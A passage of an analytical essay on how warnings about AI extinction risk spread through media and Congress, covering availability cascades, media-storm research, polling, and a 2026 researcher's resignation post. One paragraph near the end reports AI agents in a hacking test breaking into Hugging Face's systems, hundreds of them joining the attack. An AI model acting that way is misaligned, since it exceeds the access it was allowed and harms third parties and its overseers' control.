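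Even if a quarter of the House of Representatives were enough to get the rest talking about AI risk, those 109 members would be far fewer than it takes to pass a bill, and the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. The experiment is good evidence that a determined minority can overturn an arbitrary convention, but it gives campaigners little basis for deciding how many lawmakers to recruit.

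### Whether lawmakers hide their concern

The discussion so far assumes that some silent lawmakers are worried, but the evidence for that is thin. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable on AI that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

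Members of both parties spoke under their own names at a committee roundtable five months before Coxon resigned, so the event doesn't support the headline's suggestion of secrecy. Many of their worries had nothing to do with extinction. James Walkinshaw asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons asked about faked pornographic images. Crane phrased his fear as a question to witnesses, which is safer than asserting it, but members of Congress routinely do this on all kinds of subjects. The roundtable is better evidence that a few members were already concerned, and willing to say so before a small audience, than that many others were hiding the same fear.

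The comments that the Democratic ranking member made anonymously to Solender that September are evidence against widespread hidden concern. The member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. People have less reason to falsify their views when they speak anonymously, so the member probably had real doubts rather than a hidden concern that would come out once a colleague spoke first.

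Yet the same remark suggests that fear of ridicule is reasonable. If a senior member of a committee thinks less of people who make extreme predictions, a worried colleague on that committee has something to lose by repeating one. The member also asked for anonymity in a week when dozens of colleagues, most from the same party, were calling for urgent action. By then, doubt may have been the uncomfortable view to express in public, as in the bottom row of the table. One interview can't show how common any of this is.

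Lawmakers may also fear a reaction from voters that would never come. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were on issues such as health care and gun control, and that Republicans were further off. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later found a similar bias in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. None of this research was about AI, and it isn't obvious which position on AI counts as conservative. Still, a lawmaker could plausibly misjudge voters on AI too, and expect them to laugh at talk of its risks even though most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. A good local poll might lower that lawmaker's threshold for speaking more than a colleague's speech would.

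### How to tell hidden concern from absent concern

Silent lawmakers all look the same to the public, but someone who speaks first can prompt only those who are already concerned to say so. Lawmakers who have never thought about AI risk need information, and those who have thought about it and disagree need better arguments or new evidence.

Kuran's definition suggests that the most direct test is a secret ballot. Researchers could ask lawmakers in one chamber anonymously how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then compare the answers with what its members say in public. They should do this before a dramatic event, because politicians who have just spoken out have good reason to say they were worried all along.

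A list experiment can estimate how many lawmakers hold a view even if they don't trust a promise of anonymity. Researchers divide the lawmakers into two groups at random. One group sees four unrelated statements and reports only how many it agrees with. The other sees the same four plus a fifth, that AI could plausibly cause human extinction. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40 percent agree with the fifth statement, although no individual has revealed an answer. The method needs many people. With 50 lawmakers in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be roughly 39 percentage points either way, so researchers would have to pool responses from several legislatures to learn much.

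Dated records are less exact but easier to get. If a lawmaker asked for briefings on AI risk, met researchers or put written questions to companies long before speaking publicly, they were probably already interested and waiting to speak. If most of the people who speak in a sudden rush have no such history, they probably got their concern, or at least what they said, from the event or their colleagues.

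The order in which people act can also help researchers estimate thresholds. Granovetter describes David Dozier's study of family planning in 23 Korean villages, which used records of the month when each woman first adopted it. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary methods. Above half, they became much better, though Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. Researchers could look for a similar pattern among lawmakers across several bursts of attention. But a lawmaker who spoke late may have had a high threshold or may have had no opinion until that week, and researchers can't tell which from the order of speeches alone.

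## How news coverage and repetition raise a risk on the public agenda

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who has just watched footage of a plane crash will probably overrate the danger of flying. Lawmakers presumably use the shortcut too, so a warning about AI may seem more plausible to them partly because they keep hearing it.

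Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, used the term "availability cascade" for what happens when people who rely on this shortcut also watch one another. A vivid event or claim gets people talking about a risk. This makes the risk easier to recall, so it seems more likely, and more people talk about it. Some believe the claim because others seem to, as in an information cascade. Others repeat it, or stop questioning it, to protect their reputations.

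When doubters go quiet, what the public hears can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 scientists think a chemical is dangerous, 50 think it is harmless, and all of them talk to reporters equally often. Half the scientists in the news are then alarmed. If half the doubters stop giving interviews, the alarmed share rises to 67 percent, and if nine in ten stop, it rises to 91 percent.

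Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who understand this process and try to start it. They may work for a company, a charity, a newspaper or the government, and their motives may be selfish or generous. In 1989, for example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, campaigned against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. It set out to repeat its message through so many media outlets that consumers couldn't avoid it. The group estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple with a skull and crossbones over it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then many schools had stopped serving apples. The manufacturer withdrew Alar that year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000,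 and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. David Rall and Philip Landrigan still defended the science behind the campaign in 1998.

AI safety campaigners fit the definition of availability entrepreneurs, as do executives who tell vivid stories about the diseases that AI will cure.

### Love Canal and the law that followed

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example ended in a major federal law. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears.

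In early 1978, the EPA said that the pollution it had found was not threatening. That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and began going door to door to organise protests. She later appeared on national television and was invited to the White House. Her group once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she described as "a way of keeping us in the news".

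Officials soon had more to lose by doubting the danger than by accepting it. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. People who questioned the evidence risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In May 1980, the New York Times ran a front-page story on a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, and scientists later rejected it as flawed. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that month.

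In polls at the time, 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Before the year ended, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial, but the EPA had been drafting such a law before the story became national news. The case also suggests that a burst of attention most helps people who already have a bill to offer.

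The later evidence was much less frightening than the coverage. A 1982 EPA study of 6,000 soil, air and water samples reported no evidence of environmental contamination, and the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk, and that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved far more lives for much less money. But Austin and colleagues reported in 2011 that children born at Love Canal before the evacuation were more likely than expected to be premature. The danger may have been real but much smaller than residents feared.

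### Why a cascade says little about whether a warning is true

Repetition and fear of criticism can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein include the black civil rights struggle and anti-smoking campaigns among their examples of availability cascades. They say that availability campaigns often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems.

The sexual abuse of children by Catholic priests clearly shows how news coverage can make a real problem prominent. The Boston Globe published its investigation in 2002. According to the political scientist Amber Boydstun, less than 0.5 percent of the alleged assaults over the previous four decades took place that year, but 32 percent of the survivors came forward then. The coverage probably made it easier for people to talk about abuse they had suffered long before.

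Kuran and Sunstein chose cases in which they thought the public had overreacted, so their article can't show how often cascades mislead people. To estimate that fairly, researchers would need to list warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, including warnings that the public ignored.

Even Kuran and Sunstein's own cases can look different later. In 1996, TWA Flight 800 crashed, killing all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism spread, and the government quickly introduced airport security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein treated this as a costly mistake, because no evidence pointed to a bomb or missile and the measures might not save any lives. They were right to doubt the rumours, since investigators later blamed a fuel tank explosion. But two years after their article appeared, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001.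 The rumours about Flight 800 were false, but they had drawn attention to a real danger. The attacks don't show that the money was well spent, since the new measures hadn't stopped them.

The availability heuristic could distort judgements about AI in either direction. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Coxon described, so people have no real example to recall and may underrate the risk. But films supply many imaginary examples, which may lead people to overrate it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers easier to picture, but adds that this needs testing.

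Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give evidence more time to influence policy. They proposed insulating civil servants from sudden public demands, strengthening Congress's oversight of risks, and using more cost-benefit analysis and scientific peer review. They also proposed a public website where people could look up scientific information about a risk instead of relying on what they had heard.

Peer review and a public database would suit AI well, but cost-benefit analysis would be less conclusive. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 10 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000. The result would therefore vary a thousandfold with the probability chosen, and nobody can measure that probability the way the EPA measures chemicals in soil. Delay also carries a different risk, because officials can clean up a waste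 dump a few years late but could not reverse an extinction.

### An experiment with working journalists

The effect of news coverage on public discussion is hard to measure because editors choose stories that people already care about. King, Schneer and White (2017) dealt with this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by choosing publication dates at random. They recruited 48 mostly small US news outlets. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiment and 17 in trial runs, including two that did both.

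The researchers ran the experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. For each run, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject in one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then chose at random which week the articles would appear, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. Each run produced about three additional articles.

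On the first day, the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 percent, or about 4,400 posts. Over the entire week, the articles led to 13,166 additional posts, a rise of 10.4 percent. Those additional posts equal 62.7 percent of the volume on a single average day.

The articles also increased the number of different users posting about the policy area by 23.9 percent on the first day, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if people who already agreed became more willing to post.

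This is strong evidence that news coverage causes public discussion, because the random timing means outside events can't explain the average difference. Even three articles in small outlets could have this effect, and larger outlets may have a bigger one. When the New York Times published a story about fracking and drinking water, King and colleagues saw discussion of water quality rise by more than 300 percent for a day, though this was an informal observation without random timing.

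The experiment is weaker evidence for cascades. Some users may have responded to the articles and others to earlier posts, and the totals don't separate the two. Any chain reaction was short, since the effect had fallen to about zero by the sixth day. The researchers also avoided breaking news, favoured quiet weeks and didn't include AI among the 11 policy areas. They measured what people posted, so the results can't show whether the articles influenced any lawmakers.

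### Media storms and congressional hearings

Some stories receive far more coverage than any in that experiment. In *Two faces of media attention*, Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014) defined a media storm as a sudden surge in news coverage that produces sustained high attention. To count as a storm in their data, coverage had to reach at least two and a half times the previous week's level, fill at least 20 percent of the front page and last at least a week. They chose these cut-offs somewhat arbitrarily, but the definition excludes one-day sensations and subjects that are always in the news. They found that storms behaved similarly in the United States and Belgium, despite the differences between the two countries' media.

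In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tested whether Congress responds differently to news coverage during media storms. They sorted 31,034 New York Times front-page stories and 15,435 congressional hearings by subject, then compared the two month by month from 1996 to 2006 across 16 domestic topics. When a topic had seen no storm in the previous three months, each additional percentage point in its share of front-page stories was associated with a 0.26-point increase in its share of hearings. The increase was about 0.39 points if there had been one storm in that period and about 0.53 if there had been two.

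Additional coverage raised the predicted share of hearings more when there had been a storm. But the model did not always predict more hearings with a storm than with the same amount of ordinary coverage, because each storm lowered the predicted share by 2.4 points before accounting for the coverage itself. One storm therefore raised the prediction only if the topic averaged more than about 18 percent of the front page over the three months. At 10 percent, the prediction was about 1 point lower than without the storm, and at 30 percent it was about 1.6 points higher. The average topic had only about 3 percent of the front page, so a storm raised the prediction only when coverage was exceptionally heavy.

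The exact crossing point is uncertain because storms and heavy coverage usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the model. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed the two conditions separately, the association was 0.68 with storms and 0.20 without them. This gap is bigger, but only marginally significant because there were so few storms.

The study was also observational. A hurricane can cause both front-page stories and hearings, and a hearing can make news. The model explained only about 5 percent of the variation over time within each topic, so other factors mostly determined the timing of hearings. But the general result is plausible, because politicians compete to be among the first to respond to a big story, and each response puts pressure on the rest. *The political agenda-setting effect of media storms*, a study of Belgium from 2001 to 2008, also found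 that storms led to parliamentary action more often than ordinary coverage did.

In Walgrave and colleagues' analysis, the share of Americans who had told Gallup that a topic was the country's most important problem did not independently predict the next month's hearings. Committees must announce a hearing at least a week ahead and usually need a few weeks to convene it, so a media storm just before a recess may end before any committee can meet.

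### Believing in a danger without making it a priority

An availability cascade makes a risk seem more likely, but many Americans already think AI could cause human extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. In it, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

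Only about 2 percent of all voters both thought AI would probably end humanity and chose AI as a top issue, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not choose AI. People who expected extinction were barely more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue, with roughly 7 percent choosing it compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

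These voters may still care, although the headline says they "don't care". They could choose only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third would look the same as someone who never thought about it. Some may also have called extinction likely without much conviction, or may have seen no way for a politician to prevent it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thought the danger would remain theoretical for voters until they saw its effects in their own lives.

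Some polls make AI risk look like a priority because they don't force people to choose between it and other issues. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A lawmaker who wants to know whether voters will punish inaction learns more from polls that make people choose.

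If this pattern holds, persuading more people that extinction is likely may do little to raise its political priority. Frequent news coverage could do more, because it gets people to discuss the subject, as King and colleagues' experiment showed for other issues. A disaster might also raise its priority. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

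### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics object that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies versions of this argument in a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and in the work of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. The paper reconstructs the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and turns companies and politicians towards future risks. The second is that these effects distract everyone from present harms.

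Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco executives delayed regulation by demanding more research into an existing danger. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to a danger that does not yet exist. In March 2023, some of them called for a pause in developing new language models, but none paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating rules on present harms, and those rules threatened the companies' profits. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

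This timing is consistent with a deliberate strategy but doesn't establish one. Even an executive who sincerely feared AI might have refused to pause alone, since competitors would have carried on. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that companies noticed how well the message worked than that they planned it together. The message could also be true even if it serves the companies' interests.

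Swoboda and colleagues also found no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They thought ChatGPT's popularity probably explained both the funding and the growing concern about extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. But critics still need to show that warnings caused the investment and that the investment came at the expense of work on present harms.

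The best direct test of whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

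That is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals forget about bias or misinformation. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, the experiments leave open whether the warnings displace other subjects from institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Unlike a person answering a survey, who can worry about several things at once, a committee can't spend the same morning on both superintelligence and biased hiring software. A few headlines may also have less effect than months of coverage.

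Chueri and Törnberg's count of parliamentary speeches offers a rough check on the institutional version. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work nearly doubled between 2023 and early 2026, while warnings of extinction were prominent. Those warnings evidently didn't stop parliaments from talking more about jobs, though they might have slowed the increase or displaced speech about other present harms, such as bias. A better test would compare committee calendars, research grants and regulators' staffing before and after the warnings became prominent, and include countries where they never did.

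## Why one warning spreads and another does not

An availability cascade starts only if people repeat a claim. People soon stopped repeating most warnings about AI, and Coxon's was the exception. Two days after his post, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. The table compares Coxon's warning with those four and with three public statements.

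| Date | Speaker | Content | Reach | Political response within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2023 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Over 1,000 signatures at launch, later over 30,000 | UNESCO urged governments to apply its AI ethics guidelines |
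| May 1, 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, on leaving Google | AI may overtake people much sooner than he had thought | New York Times interview, no view count | White House met AI executives on May 4, with no clear link to Hinton |
| May 30, 2023 | Center for AI Safety, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Over 350 signatures at launch | British prime minister said his government was looking at it |
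| May 17, 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | 6.1 million views | No broad response |
| October 22, 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, with signatories from Hinton to Steve Bannon | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | Over 800 signatures at launch, later over 100,000 | No broad response |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | No broad response |
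| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees | The US government should support tools for deliberately pacing AI | Over 1,100 signatures | No broad response |
| September 8, 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million views in a day | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |

The reach column mixes signatures with views, so most rows are hard to compare. Coxon, Leike and Sharma are the fairest to compare because all three announced on X that they had resigned from a leading AI company. "No broad response" means that few, if any, lawmakers reacted in public.

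### Coxon's post and the replies

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a seven-post thread, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He later told CNN that current models could not cause extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared future systems that could improve themselves faster than people could supervise them.

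Several people who still worked at the two companies then backed him. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, confirmed that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction. According to Common Dreams, he said they keep building it partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the current pace "frankly terrifying", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

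By the next day, Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On September 13 it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the technology blogger paddo. That was 28 times as many views as Leike's post had.

### The message

Coxon named two companies, an outcome and a date, and readers could repeat his claim in one sentence. Leike mainly criticised OpenAI's priorities, so Lichtenberg goes too far in calling his post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma, in the letter quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

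But the extinction statement of May 2023 was just as blunt, was only 22 words long, and was signed by the people running the companies. The idea wasn't new to the public either. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Researchers had also been open about the risk. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a large 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 to 10 percent.

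Plain wording may therefore help explain why Coxon's post spread further than Leike's or Sharma's, but it can't explain why equally plain warnings in 2023 didn't have the same effect on lawmakers.

### The messenger

Seniority does not explain why Coxon's warning spread further than Hinton's. Hinton had already won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, when he left Google, and he won a Nobel Prize the following year. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and had almost no online presence, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

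Coxon's financial sacrifice didn't cause the initial spread of his warning. He was an ordinary employee who resigned two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, but he disclosed this to Axios the day after the thread, when the first post already had its 115 million views. His sacrifice may have persuaded some lawmakers and journalists later, since statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight.

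Daniel Kokotajlo had already made a similar sacrifice. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. His departure made news, but got far less coverage than Coxon's.

Readers may also have found Coxon's alarm more surprising than Leike's or Sharma's because he had built the technology, whereas they had led safety teams. This does not distinguish him from Hinton, who had also built it.

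A computer simulation suggests that the messenger generally matters less than people assume. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds linked thousands of simulated people in random networks. Each person had a threshold, as in Granovetter's model, but reacted only to the people who influenced them. Watts and Dodds then compared how an idea spread when it started with an ordinary person and when it started with someone in the top 10 percent by number of people influenced.

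In Watts and Dodds's model, highly influential people started larger cascades on average, but in most versions the advantage was modest, often smaller than their additional connections would suggest. Whether a large cascade happened depended mainly on whether there were enough easily influenced people, connected closely enough to pass the idea on. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size has little to do with the spark. The model shows that a large cascade can start without a highly influential person. However, the results depend on assumptions about how people are connected and how easily they are influenced, and in some versions influential people mattered much more.

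### Endorsement by colleagues

Many observers thought the warning spread because of the replies to it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. paddo argued that people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time several of them confirmed the accusation.

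This is plausible, because a reader who can't judge the science can still notice that a company's own staff agree with its critic. But Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread began, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter hostile to the campaign for AI regulation. If the post already had tens of millions of views by then, his reply can't have caused them. Some colleagues may also have replied because the post was spreading. A minute-by-minute view count would help settle this, but X hasn't published one.

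The earlier warnings are a problem for this explanation too. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the 1,100 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Coxon resigned. Far more insiders signed it than replied to Coxon, and some were more senior than Hubinger. However, the letter asked for policy tools in careful language, while Hubinger's reply gave his own estimate of the chance that everyone would die.

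The replies seem to have been only partly what some commentators called a preference cascade, in which people admit to views they had been hiding. Insiders had voiced their fears publicly for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement in 2023, and a year before the replies he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". But insiders had usually spoken in response to an interviewer or in a joint statement, and had seldom confirmed an accusation against their own employer.

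Of these eight warnings, only Coxon's was an accusation that insiders confirmed within hours. That combination may well be much more powerful than an accusation alone or a joint letter, but there is no similar case to compare it with.

### An audience already uneasy about AI

When Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centers were hardly a political issue. Lichtenberg cites polling and research by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, all of which found that opinion on data centers shifted in February and March 2026 from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania,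 who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

The other change was that AI systems had done something alarming without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Coxon called such events "warning shots". They were far from catastrophic, but they gave readers who doubted that AI could act against its makers' wishes a real example of it doing so.

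In the early hours of September 8, the day of Coxon's post, reports also spread on X that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Josh of Arc (2026) notes in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* that the first reports exaggerated, because the model hadn't solved the full problem. Even so, by the time Coxon posted, many people on X were probably already talking about how capable AI had become.

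This background explains the difference between 2023 and 2026 better than the message or the messenger does. It also fits Watts and Dodds's model, in which the state of the network matters more than who starts the cascade. Sharma's resignation came just as opinion was turning, so it may have been slightly too early.

"Pacing the Frontier" is again the main difficulty for this explanation. By July, most Americans opposed local data centers, and the letter came after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test, yet it didn't set off a reaction comparable to the one in September. People may have been more worried by then, since METR's report and OpenAI's own account of the attack came out only in late August, but two months is a short time for worry to grow enough to explain such a large difference.

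It is unclear why anger about electricity bills would make people share a post about extinction. The anger may have made people more willing to believe anything bad about AI companies, or lawmakers may have seen that criticising those companies was popular. Researchers could check whether people in areas with data center disputes shared the post more often than similar people elsewhere.

### How much luck matters

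The conditions in September could have been favourable without making Coxon's success likely. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, so its downloads showed how appealing each song was without social influence. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds". The same songs competed separately in each world, and people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

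Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The most popular songs got a larger share of downloads in these worlds than in the group that saw no download counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The song ranked 26th for appeal came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

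X's feed also tends to favour posts that are already getting a response. If warnings spread like the songs, a warning needs some minimum appeal, and beyond that a few early shares may determine whether it reaches a million people or a hundred million. The comparison is loose, because the songs competed at the same time while the warnings came months or years apart. There is also no way to repeat September 2026 to see how often Coxon's post would spread widely.

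Early shares can also come from people the writer already knows. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. A communications firm also helped arrange media appearances, according to a Pirate Wires investigation described in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

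Critics attribute the post's success to this help, which may have supplied the early visibility that mattered in the music experiment. But the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence had organisations and famous signatories behind them, so a planned launch doesn't guarantee a huge audience.

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking gradually became true, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Promotion can therefore make an average product much more popular, but a very appealing product can eventually succeed even when others are promoted over it.

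### Broadcasts and chains

A post can reach millions because a few large accounts show it to their followers, or because people influence each other in a long chain, each passing it on to friends. To distinguish the two, Sharad Goel, Ashton Anderson and colleagues, in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), studied about a billion news stories, videos, images and petitions shared on Twitter. They drew a tree for each item showing who had got it from whom, then calculated the average number of steps between any two people in the tree.

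If one account passes an item directly to 100 others, the average distance between any two of the accounts is 1.98 steps, because almost every pair is linked through the original account. If the item instead passes along a single line of 101 people, the average is 34 steps. Goel and colleagues found that popular items spread in ways that covered the full range from a pure broadcast to a long branching chain, and that the number of people an item reached was a poor guide to how it had spread. In general, an item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast.

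No one has published such a tree for Coxon's post, but the repost figures give some indication of how it spread. Coxon's post had about 170 times as many views as Sharma's but only about 33 times as many reposts, or about one repost for every 1,030 views compared with one for every 200. Large accounts and X's recommendation system may therefore explain much of the gap in views. Coxon's repost rate may also be lower because the post reached more people with little interest in AI, who would be less likely to share it. The figures also cover different periods, 48 hours for Sharma's post and nearly five days for Coxon's.

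### What a view count measures

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but views don't measure how many people saw a post, because X can count the same person more than once, for example on a phone and on a computer. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post. X's recommendation system puts posts in front of users who haven't asked for them. Fortune (2024) reported that, in an earlier test, the system showed Musk's political posts to new users regardless of their interests. X can change the system at any time, so views from 2024 and 2026 may not be comparable.

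In August 2026, X uncovered about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, some of which posted about data centers, according to OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026). There is no evidence that they promoted Coxon's post.

Surveys measure reach better. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That news grew out of the response to Coxon's post, so the reaction spread well beyond X. But the poll didn't ask about his post, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

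The same poll suggests that opinion hardly moved. Thirty-nine percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, but a three-point rise could be due to chance with samples of about this size. Far more people heard the warning than heard Leike's or Sharma's, but most of them may not have changed their opinion.

### Explaining one success after the fact

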